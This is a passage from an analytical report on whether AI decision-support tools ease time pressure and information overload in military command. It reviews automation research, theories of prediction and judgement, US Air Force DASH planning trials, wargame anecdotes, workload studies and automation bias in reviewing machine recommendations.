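The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, is less hostile to decision support. In its 2019 position paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, it accepted that such systems could help people obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians by gathering and analysing information more quickly and widely. It objected to how the systems might be used, warning that relying too heavily on their analyses could lead to worse decisions and that people may need to make decisions at human speed, even where machines could go faster. The ICRC is stricter about weapons and, as Hehir notes, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

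Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" AI would take over technical details and leave people more time for higher-level choices, including compliance with the law of war. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that, in practice, incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine formal human oversight. If they are right, the time saved is most likely to go into extra strikes when superiors reward volume and no rule protects time for deliberation.

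Sometimes, however, more action is a reasonable use of the time. A mobile missile launcher may drive away during a long discussion and fire at a city that evening. Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants them to redesign it rather than abandon it. Under this redesign, allied governments would agree in advance which judgements must remain human, and would use the same technology to improve oversight. They could, for instance, guarantee the policy adviser an hour to consider any planned strike in a populated area, but exempt strikes on launchers that are about to fire. How well this worked would depend largely on how often commanders claimed the exemption.

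### Less practice

Bainbridge wrote mainly about what happens to people after a machine takes over their work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She called this ironic because designers often distrust operators, yet leave them to handle the situations the designers couldn't solve.

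Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use.

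Operators also need a sense of what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time, and must act on minimal information or wait. A targeting officer who gets 72 seconds per decision, the average implied by the Army's hopes for a 20-person cell, could not build that understanding for each target and would have to bring it from earlier work.

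Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that organisations often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than people do, then ask a person to confirm that its decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the person can't follow every step as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

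The half-hour limit on attention applies to screens where almost nothing happens, so it fits a crew watching an automated air defence system on a quiet night better than a targeting cell with a constant stream of proposals. Loss of skill could affect both. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. An officer who has only ever chosen from Maven's suggestions may likewise find it harder than its first users did to tell when an algorithm is failing.

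The damage also depends on how quickly people have to take over. A planning staff that can wait an hour after the software fails has time to recover its understanding of the situation, but the crew of a ship under attack does not. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds, so her argument does not always support giving control back to a person.

She also reported evidence that automation can help under pressure. In one set of experiments, people performed better with manual control when they had a single simple task, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots said that with the autopilot on they planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply during aircraft emergencies. The researchers thought the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things. Automating routine work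 can therefore give people time to think, as supporters claim, even if long reliance on the machine leaves them less able to manage without it.

Lawmakers often try to solve the problem by requiring a human somewhere in the process. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is weak at something and add a person to compensate, without asking whether that person can do the job. The Marine officer who wanted software to process data so that people could interpret it relied on a similar division of labor. Bainbridge had already reported that such lists were no longer sufficient, because they ignore how people and machines work together and how people maintain the skills they need.

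Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI, thinks the difficulty goes beyond any one person's training. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, she argues that these systems distribute agency between people and machines across many places and connected systems, and that some arrangements leave more room for human choice than others. By the time a target reaches the approving officer, other people and programs may have decided which area to search, which detections to keep and how to rank them. Even a well-trained officer can't restore an option that was removed earlier. Bode therefore doubts that armed forces can treat the matter as a straightforward design problem.

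Still, Bainbridge's suggestions would deal with part of it. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed "laughable". Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to work in a way and at a pace they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She also suggested that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. For a targeting cell, this would mean regularly building some target files without the software and using part of the time it saves for practice.

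## The case that the result depends on the task and the organisation

In the experiments Bainbridge described, an autopilot helped with some tasks and not with others. A third camp expects the same of military automation and tries to predict which tasks a machine will make easier and what a headquarters must do to benefit.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay set out the main theory in "Prediction and Judgment" (*International Security*, 2022). They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement needed to use it, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Armed forces at war are often short of both data and agreement about what they want, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect heavier use of AI to make people more important.

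They use "prediction" and "judgement" in narrow senses, defined in their earlier essay for Brookings. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a blurred image as well as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The essay sorts military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is.

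| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine will act anyway. For example, a weapon programmed to destroy launchers may fire on a fuel truck that looks like one. When the data are good but the goal is unclear, software can help with overload, but people have to put a lot of effort into guiding it and auditing its results.

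Forecasting ammunition use belongs in the top left box. Suppose an artillery unit has fired about 300 rounds a day for a month, and the forecast has rarely been more than 60 rounds too low. The commander has already made the judgement by ordering that the guns must not run out, so the software can add a margin of 60 and request 360 rounds a day. The staff can check the forecast against the count each evening, or 30 times a month. But the data are plentiful only while the fighting stays much the same. On the first day of an offensive, last month's figures are a poor guide to demand, and the task moves to the risky box. It may be in that box from the start if stock reports are incomplete.

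Suppose an enemy column is moving towards a river crossing. It may be about to attack there, or it may be trying to draw the defender's reserve away from a nearby town. Software can count the vehicles and look for bridging equipment, but its estimate of the enemy's intent will be weak because few past cases resemble this one and the enemy is trying to mislead the defender.

Even a sound estimate of the probability that the attack on the crossing is real would not settle where to send the reserve. Call that probability *p*, and let *R* be the harm from leaving the crossing unguarded if the attack is real and *T* the harm from leaving the town unguarded if it isn't. The commander should move the reserve to the river if *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *T*. If *p* is 60%, that means moving it unless losing the town would be more than one and a half times as bad as losing the crossing. The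 software supplies *p*, but someone still has to decide how to weigh harm to a town full of civilians against the loss of a bridge.

The same formula shows a weakness in the theory. If *p* rises to 90%, the commander should move the reserve unless losing the town would be nine times as bad, and most officers could agree on that without much discussion. Better prediction can therefore make judgement less important in a single decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is more convincing for a whole organisation, because when predictions are easier to produce, there will be more of them, and somebody may have to decide what to do about each new one. A headquarters would then have more decisions to make, which is close to what critics of automation fear.

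### Pfaff's three kinds of fit

The theory of prediction and judgement deals more with tasks than with the staff who perform them. Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired Army colonel, concentrates on the staff. He observed the XVIII Airborne Corps' targeting experiments over four years. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI speeds up a headquarters and also redistributes mental work across a network of people, software, displays and procedures. In his account, officers spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time testing what it means.

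Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle in a photograph, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery involves intentions, deception or changing priorities, and more data may not solve it. It is reasonable to trust software with puzzles based on its past accuracy, because an analyst can check its answers against the photograph. When software predicts an enemy's plan, the analyst has nothing to check the prediction against yet. Pfaff therefore proposes using three measures to judge how well the whole arrangement of people and tools fits its surroundings.

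*Representational fit* is how well the system shows people the situation, including useful detail and uncertainty. One test Pfaff suggests is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases the model finds). Suppose 24 enemy convoys behave unusually in a week. One model raises 36 alerts, of which 18 are right, so its precision is 50% and its recall 75%. Another raises 16 alerts, of which 12 are right, so its precision is 75% and its recall 50%. Both have an F1 score of 0.6, but the first gives the staff 18 false alarms to check and misses six convoys, while the second gives them four false alarms and misses 12. An overloaded staff needs to see precision and recall separately, because the F1 score does not show this difference in workload.

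*Inferential fit* is how well the system helps people form and compare explanations. Pfaff imagines armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too widely for a normal defence and too irregularly for an attack. They may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable, such as an air defence battery. A system with good inferential fit would keep both explanations in view and help the staff look for evidence that could distinguish between them, such as radar signals or supply trucks. Pfaff would have officers score each explanation on how well it accounts for the evidence, whether it agrees with what they already know and whether it is firm enough to act on.

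*Adaptive fit* is how well people and software correct themselves as results come in. If the enemy starts using wooden tanks as decoys, for instance, the staff should notice that strikes are hitting them, and the model should soon stop nominating them as targets. Pfaff would rescore every measure in each cycle and watch the trend. Like Boyd, he puts adapting faster than the enemy ahead of deciding faster.

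But a fast battle may not leave time for adaptation. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only after people have repaired it in use. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. The missile shield would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Maven's developers improved it between exercises, so its record provides little evidence of how well a unit could fix the software during a battle.

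### Limits on use

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) makes similar distinctions. It says commanders should ask whether a system has a well-defined purpose, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what its users and software can do together in a particular setting. It also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can predict where a shell will land far more reliably than how a garrison will respond. The paper also warns that large language models can produce wrong information in confident language, along with invented justifications for it.

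CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which their forces may use a system. For example, a headquarters might allow route-planning software throughout a campaign, but allow target-ranking software only where the terrain resembles its training images, and suspend its use when snow falls. CSET also recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit to record errors and mishaps. These precautions take time, which reduces the net time the software saves.

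Such rules only work if people say which software they mean. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that most criticism of military AI treats it as one thing, although the term covers decision support, weapons, logistics and office work. They show that even decision-support systems differ greatly. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, sound detectors and social media posts, while Clearview AI matches faces against a collection that the company says includes 2 billion images from Russian social media. Having too many streams of data is a concern with MetaConstellation, but the more obvious danger with face matching is identifying the wrong person.

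Their argument challenges both of the other camps. Hasty approval of airstrikes is no reason to reject software that schedules trucks, nor does success in scheduling trucks show that a similar tool will choose targets well. The same caution applies to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's attempt to extend Maven's gains to other staff work. But naming the system isn't enough, because a single system can do very different tasks. Maven, for example, can both plan supply routes and rank buildings to bomb. Wood and colleagues mostly set aside how forces deploy each system, though they acknowledge that context usually matters more than the system itself in deciding whether its use is acceptable.

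### Delegating decisions

If automation produces more decisions than a commander can handle, the commander can let subordinates make some of them. This is the doctrine of mission command, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and how much risk they will accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The doctrine goes back to the Prussian Army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. It is also a form of the remedy van Creveld preferred.

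Suppose a division headquarters receives 60 strike requests a day and needs 20 minutes to consider each, which adds up to 20 hours of work. If it passes the decisions to four brigades, each has 15 requests and five hours of work. The brigades work in parallel and probably know more about the places concerned. But each brigade needs people qualified to decide, and somebody has to make sure that two brigades don't attack the same building or each other's troops.

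Goldfarb and Lindsay explain in a Brookings essay why technology could ease or worsen the burden on decision-makers. If commanders can specify a judgement in advance, software can apply it to thousands of cases, which encourages them to keep decisions at the top. If cases vary too much for that, people lower down must make more judgements of their own. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second situation to be common in war, so they think junior soldiers will need political sense and enough technical skill to repair their software. A force that bought the tools without paying to teach these demanding skills would probably see less relief from time pressure and information overload.

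In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending delegation to machines. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", broadly the principle that people should keep real control over the use of force. Hepworth and colleagues think this principle assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. Under meaningful human command, a person would instead give machines a purpose and limits, much as a commander briefs a subordinate. This could ease the load on someone directing many machines at once.

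Comparing a machine to a subordinate works least well when the orders stop making sense. A lieutenant ordered to blow up a bridge who finds it full of refugees can work out that the commander would not want it destroyed, and is accountable for the choice. Mission command relies on this kind of initiative and on trust between people who know each other's competence. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. If a commander using a machine has to foresee the refugees and every similar case, the work moves from the battle to the planning. That may be worthwhile when time is short, but it suits tasks in which the judgement is already settled.

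### Testing the third view

The claim that the result depends on the task and the organisation is hard to disprove unless it leads to predictions that the other two views do not make. Supporters of automation expect it to save time across most staff work, and critics expect those savings to disappear. If the third view is right, the same software in the same headquarters should save a lot of time on ammunition forecasts and little on judging the enemy's intent. The savings should shrink when the enemy learns to deceive the software, and units with accurate records and trained operators should gain more than other units using the same software.

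This view also implies that jobs will move more than they disappear. Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to develop more elaborate procedures, possibly too elaborate for anyone to manage. It would be evidence against him if a force automated widely and then did its work equally well with fewer people in total, including contractors and data specialists. The example of the 20-person targeting cell can't settle the question without a count of the people outside the cell who supported it.

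The theory cannot be refuted if its defenders classify tasks after seeing the results. For example, the Brookings table lists targeting errors under risky automation, yet the XVIII Airborne Corps reported its greatest success in targeting. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that exercises on a practice range offer plentiful data and settled goals, but the same kind of reply could explain away any result.

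A fair test would have officers rate a set of tasks before anyone used the software. To measure how settled the judgement was, researchers could give ten officers the same facts and probabilities and see how often they chose the same option. They would then randomly assign teams to work with or without the tool, and record the quality of the results and the total time, including checking. If the tool saved 40% of the time on every task, whatever its rating, the theory would be wrong and the case that automation eases time pressure would look much stronger. If checking used up the savings even on the best-rated tasks, the result would support the critics.

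Pfaff's version is harder to test. He accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until after its execution, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. He also describes a good-enough fit as one that is better than any competitor's. If fit means doing better than the enemy, then "good fit brings an advantage" is true by definition. His separate measures avoid this circularity if staffs score them before they know the outcome. Units with high scores should then do better than units with low ones over many exercises, even if luck decides some of them.

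Newer software may also turn some judgement into prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before commands used large language models to help develop courses of action, and Pfaff expects such models to take on parts of the more abstract work. A model trained on a commander's past choices could predict what that commander would want. The commander would still have to decide whether to follow the prediction, but if the model's drafts rarely needed correction, tasks now in the bottom row of the table would become more like those in the top row.

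## What planning experiments show about speed and workload

The US Air Force has come close to running a test that could settle this, in which crews work on planning problems with and without a tool. Since April 2025 it has run a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams write planning tools during each trial, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets, try the tools in a simulated war. Each of the three trials in 2025 covered one small part of planning. The Air Force reports large gains in speed, but it also designed the trials, judged the plans and chose which figures to announce.

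### DASH 1 and DASH 2

According to MilitarySpot, the first trial tested software that recommends what a crew could do about a target, a function the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". American and Canadian personnel took part. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the trial, claims in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) that machine support can greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions, but he gives no figures for either. The Air Force later claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

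DASH 2, in July 2025, covered "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Crews often have to choose a combination of systems. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said he might need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Six company teams and one team of Air Force engineers watched crews do this unaided, then built tools that ranked the options. Crews tested the tools in 45-minute simulations and told the developers what was wrong, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The final runs compared crews with and without the tools.

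The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. It describes their accuracy as "on par with human performance".

Estimates of how much faster the machines were vary widely. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the trials, said the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. On those figures, the software finished 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated that it produced plans at 400 times the human rate. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop the gain was sixteen-fold, and an airman in the trial said the unaided process took about ten minutes. The sixteen-fold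 figure would make sense if it included the time a person took to choose an option, but Ohlund was describing the machines' recommendations. The eight-second figure excludes the time a crew needs to understand the plans.

Claude was less positive about the plans' quality than the official account was. He said the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is software picking a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. That plan looks sensible on a screen, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the weather will reject it. He blamed the two-week deadline for the missing checks and expected later versions to do better. Ohlund said correcting one algorithm would have raised one vendor's share of valid plans from about 70% to more than 90%.

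Claude's criticism and the official claim of parity can both be true if the crews' plans were often flawed too. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that they found it hard to use the other services' weapons and sensors included in the scenario. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The tool offered him an option he would not have considered, which is a benefit even if it saves no time.

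### DASH 3

The third trial, in September 2025, moved from choosing weapons to drafting whole courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley gives the Air Force's results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

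These are the strongest published results in favour of automation, because the machine was both faster and better. But they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the announcement doesn't include scores for the other tools or the best crew. If six companies' tools had scored from 50% to 97%, a commander who bought one at random would have reason to expect much less than 97%.

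Ohlund gave further caveats in a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews usually work with classified networks and real performance data, but the trial used unclassified approximations so that companies could take part without months of security checks. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. People often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, whereas the computer does not forget, Ohlund said.

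Because the material was unfamiliar, 48% is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work. But real crises also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so DASH 3 is a fair test of one kind of overload. A tool that can apply every line of a 20-page briefing would help a crew that can't apply it all themselves.

But people did much of the reading for the winning tool. Its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The one-minute figure covers generating the plans, not this preparation. In a war, missile stocks and orders change daily, so somebody would have to keep doing that work, probably at a headquarters already short of time.

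Weather got little attention. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced airfield closures or delays by hand. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs), but another participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Any comparison with the 19 minutes should include the time she needed to finish those plans, which the Air Force's announcement doesn't give. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

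### Illustration: checking 300 plans

DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. If an officer spent 30 seconds checking each one, a single problem would take two and a half hours, and all 20 would take 50 hours. At Claude's rate of three plans in 16 minutes, a crew needs five minutes and 20 seconds to write a plan by hand, almost 11 times as long as the officer would need to check one. But the Air Force reported 30 times as many options as crews produced alone, so checking them all would take nearly three times as much work as the crews did writing their own.

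An officer would not need to read all 300 plans. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the officer could start at the top and stop at the first plan that works. If 70% of the plans are valid and the errors are scattered at random, this takes 1.4 checks on average, or 43 seconds, so having a large number of plans does not add to the officer's workload.

Errors from one program are unlikely to be random, though. If the software ignores cloud, every plan that depends on an infrared sensor has the same flaw, and the top ten may all fail. An officer in a hurry may also miss the problem, since thirty seconds is a short time to compare a weapon's sensor with the forecast. A commander who stops at the first workable plan can finish the check in 43 seconds, but has to rely on the software's ranking of the other 299 as worse and loses the benefit of choosing among hundreds of options.

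### Illustration: one step out of 13

Breaking Defense points out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan its forces can carry out. Suppose each step takes 19 minutes by hand, or 247 minutes in total. If software generates courses of action in one minute, the total falls by 18 minutes, or about 7%, to 229 minutes, and making that step instant would save only one more minute.

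The steps are unlikely to take equal time. If drafting plans took half of the 247 minutes and the tool sped it up by the same proportion, it would save about 117 minutes, or 47% of the total. A step's share of the total time therefore matters more than whether the software takes eight seconds or 60. Ammunition supply has the same limit, because planning a delivery faster does not shorten the drive.

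Speeding up one step can also lengthen the next. Suppose comparing three plans takes 19 minutes, and the time rises in proportion to the number of plans. If the software supplies ten, the comparison takes 63 minutes. The extra 44 minutes outweigh the 18 saved on drafting, so the whole process is slower. A headquarters could avoid this by asking for only three plans, but it would give up the extra options that the Air Force presents as one of the tools' main advantages.

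### The May 2026 trial

The Air Force next combined several functions in a two-week trial called MASH in May 2026. Software first recommended actions against a target, then matched weapons to those actions, then added whatever support the mission needed. Different teams had written the parts, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the parts. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the air battle managers.

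If these were three of the 13 steps and each fell from 19 minutes to one, the saving would be 54 of 247 minutes, or 22%. One participant reported a much larger gain. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the tool it could complete five or six in that time. His measure is more useful than a program's response time because it covers a job that people had to finish.

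This is still one captain's recollection, and the tool was not the only change. His team had practised for a week, and the developers sat behind the operators and altered the software in response to their comments. A unit in the field would have neither advantage at first. Starting half the crews with the tool and half without it, then swapping them, would help separate the effect of practice from that of the software. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the results was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

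### A staff that began with the machine's plan

DASH's published times mostly stop when the software produces an answer. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what officers in another exercise did after receiving one. On 18 July 2025, a team at the US Army War College played a wargame about US Army forces in the Pacific. The team had access to Donovan, a commercial system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the players from using it because of lessons from earlier experiments. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

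The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players built on it and took 30 minutes to realise that it wouldn't work. Even then, one player defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf argue that the first answer anchored the team, keeping its later thinking too close to that answer, and that the delay in changing course nearly lost the team the game.

In DASH 3, Lieutenant Nguyen regarded an imperfect machine plan as a good place to start. The War College team also started from an imperfect machine plan, but lost half an hour. The kind of flaw may explain the difference. A battle manager can correct a detail in an 80% solution, but a staff may have to abandon a plan that needs resources the force doesn't have, along with everything they have built on it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staffs think about a problem before they consult the software.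 That would probably make anchoring less likely, but it would take some of the time the software is meant to save.

Wilcox and Metcalf report another exercise from the same month, in which Army strategists in training drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of the students raised Taiwan, and the software didn't prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make inferences about situations without precedent. One exercise can't support so general a claim, especially since the scenario didn't mention Taiwan and the students missed it too. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and they didn't time the teams or measure their workload.

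### Evidence on workload

A crew can plan faster and still be just as busy, for example if it receives more problems, so researchers have to measure workload as well as speed. Many use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demands, physical demands and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration.

The Air Force's human performance specialists collected workload data at DASH 2, but the Department of War announcement gives no figures. They collected more at another DASH trial in July 2026. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in that trial, said a well-designed team of people and machines could "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports her conclusion without the measurements behind it, so readers can't tell how large the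 relief was or whether it lasted when the number of tasks rose.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) measured speed and workload on different tasks in a small pilot study with the Brazilian Air Force. They built an assistant that searches military manuals offline, since analysts can't send classified images or doctrine to an outside server. Four experienced image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, using only the manual. They took 26.5 minutes on average. Three got every answer right, and the fourth, who was the fastest at 15 minutes, got eight. The assistant, running by itself on a laptop, also got eight right and took 7.1 minutes.

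The model took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes when the researchers also required a justification of two to four lines, which an analyst would need to check the answer. This cut the time saved over the average analyst from 19.4 minutes to 6.2, not counting the time needed to read the justifications. Another model took 38 minutes with justifications, longer than the average analyst. Better hardware would shorten these times, because the larger models didn't fit in the laptop's graphics memory, but it wouldn't help a person read the justifications faster.

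The four analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7 and their effort at 5. These ratings show that the task is hard, but not whether the assistant makes it easier, because no analyst used it. Dantas and colleagues plan to repeat the task with the assistant.

An experiment outside the armed forces addresses the question more directly. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers to solve manufacturing problems. Some used a conventional dashboard of charts and tables, and others used a chatbot based on a large language model. Each person completed three tasks of increasing complexity. The researchers raised the information load by increasing the number of separate facts a person had to find and combine, and measured perceived workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

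| Study | Speed | Quality | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Under 10 seconds for machines, 10 to 16 minutes for people | Similar error rates | Data collected, no figures announced |
| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute for machines, about 19 for people | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people | No figures announced |
| MASH | One captain's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one | No figures announced | No figures announced |
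| Army War College wargame | Not measured | Observers' account of a flawed plan | Not measured |
| Brazilian pilot | 7.1 or 20.3 minutes for the assistant, 26.5 for people | 8 out of 10 for the assistant, 9.5 on average for people | Measured only for work without the assistant |
| Industrial experiment | Chatbot faster on the less demanding tasks | No consistent difference | Lower with the chatbot, but less so on complex tasks |

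Participants reported less workload with the chatbot than with the dashboard, and they finished the less demanding tasks sooner. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions, and participants' ratings of their own data skills didn't reliably predict who would benefit from the chatbot. Figliè and colleagues conclude that a chatbot makes information easier to reach, but that complex decisions still benefit from a display people can inspect as a whole. For example, a dashboard can show six machines at once, while someone who asks a chatbot about them one at a time has to remember the earlier answers or scroll back.

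The participants were managers in an online study, nobody was trying to deceive them, and the information didn't change while they worked. The study also compared one piece of software with another, rather than with paper. The result still fits the view that relief depends on the task, and it counts against the expectation that a chat interface helps most when overload is worst.

The result from Figliè and colleagues seems to conflict with DASH 3, where the software did best on complicated problems with a lot to read. But the Air Force scored plans that the software had written, while Figliè and colleagues scored decisions that people made with software's help. A program may process 20 pages of data easily and still produce an answer that takes its user just as much effort to understand. The Air Force would need to publish its workload ratings alongside its planning times, for the same crews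 on the same problems, to show how often that happens in a command post.

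## Whether people under time pressure catch a machine's mistakes

Military planners who worry about bad machine advice usually say that an officer will check it, which helps only if the officer notices mistakes. If people who have about a minute per target approve wrong recommendations almost as readily as right ones, their review adds formal approval but little judgement. The experiments closest to targeting give good evidence that people defer to machines, but much weaker evidence about how a deadline affects that deference.

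### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). Patriot missile crews made errors of commission in 2003, when they acted on their system's misidentification of friendly aircraft. An error of omission could occur if software fails to detect an ambulance parked beside a missile launcher, because the officer may never look for one.

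Time pressure probably makes it harder for people to catch what the software misses. They can quickly confirm a vehicle it has marked, but to find one it missed they have to search the whole picture, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better. A human check therefore improves accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds. Suppose software is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. In 100 recommendations, the reviewer would correct four of the ten mistakes but overrule four or five of the 90 right answers, so accuracy would not improve. If the software were right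 only 60% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 16 of the 40 mistakes and overrule three of the 60 right answers.

Let *r* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces mistakes only when *c* × (1 − *r*) is greater than *w* × *r*, so a more accurate machine needs a more discerning reviewer. Review also has purposes besides accuracy. An officer may agree that a vehicle is a tank and still cancel the strike because it would serve no purpose, a benefit that a count of identification errors wouldn't measure.

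### Recommendations and information

Some kinds of automated help seem to weaken checking more than others. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly units should attack which enemy units. The software either only organised the information or recommended a decision in one of three formats. It was right in either 80% or 60% of cases.

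People were faster with reliable help than by hand. When the 80% version made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the software had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the 60% version, mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases. A likely explanation is that people stop checking a tool that is usually right, but still have to compare the options themselves when it only lists facts. The sample was small, and the researchers did not vary time pressure. The result also does not mean that the less reliable tool is safer. For example, using invented figures, if officers corrected 30% of the 80% tool's mistakes and 60% of the 60% tool's, 14 mistakes per 100 decisions would remain with the first and 16 with the second.

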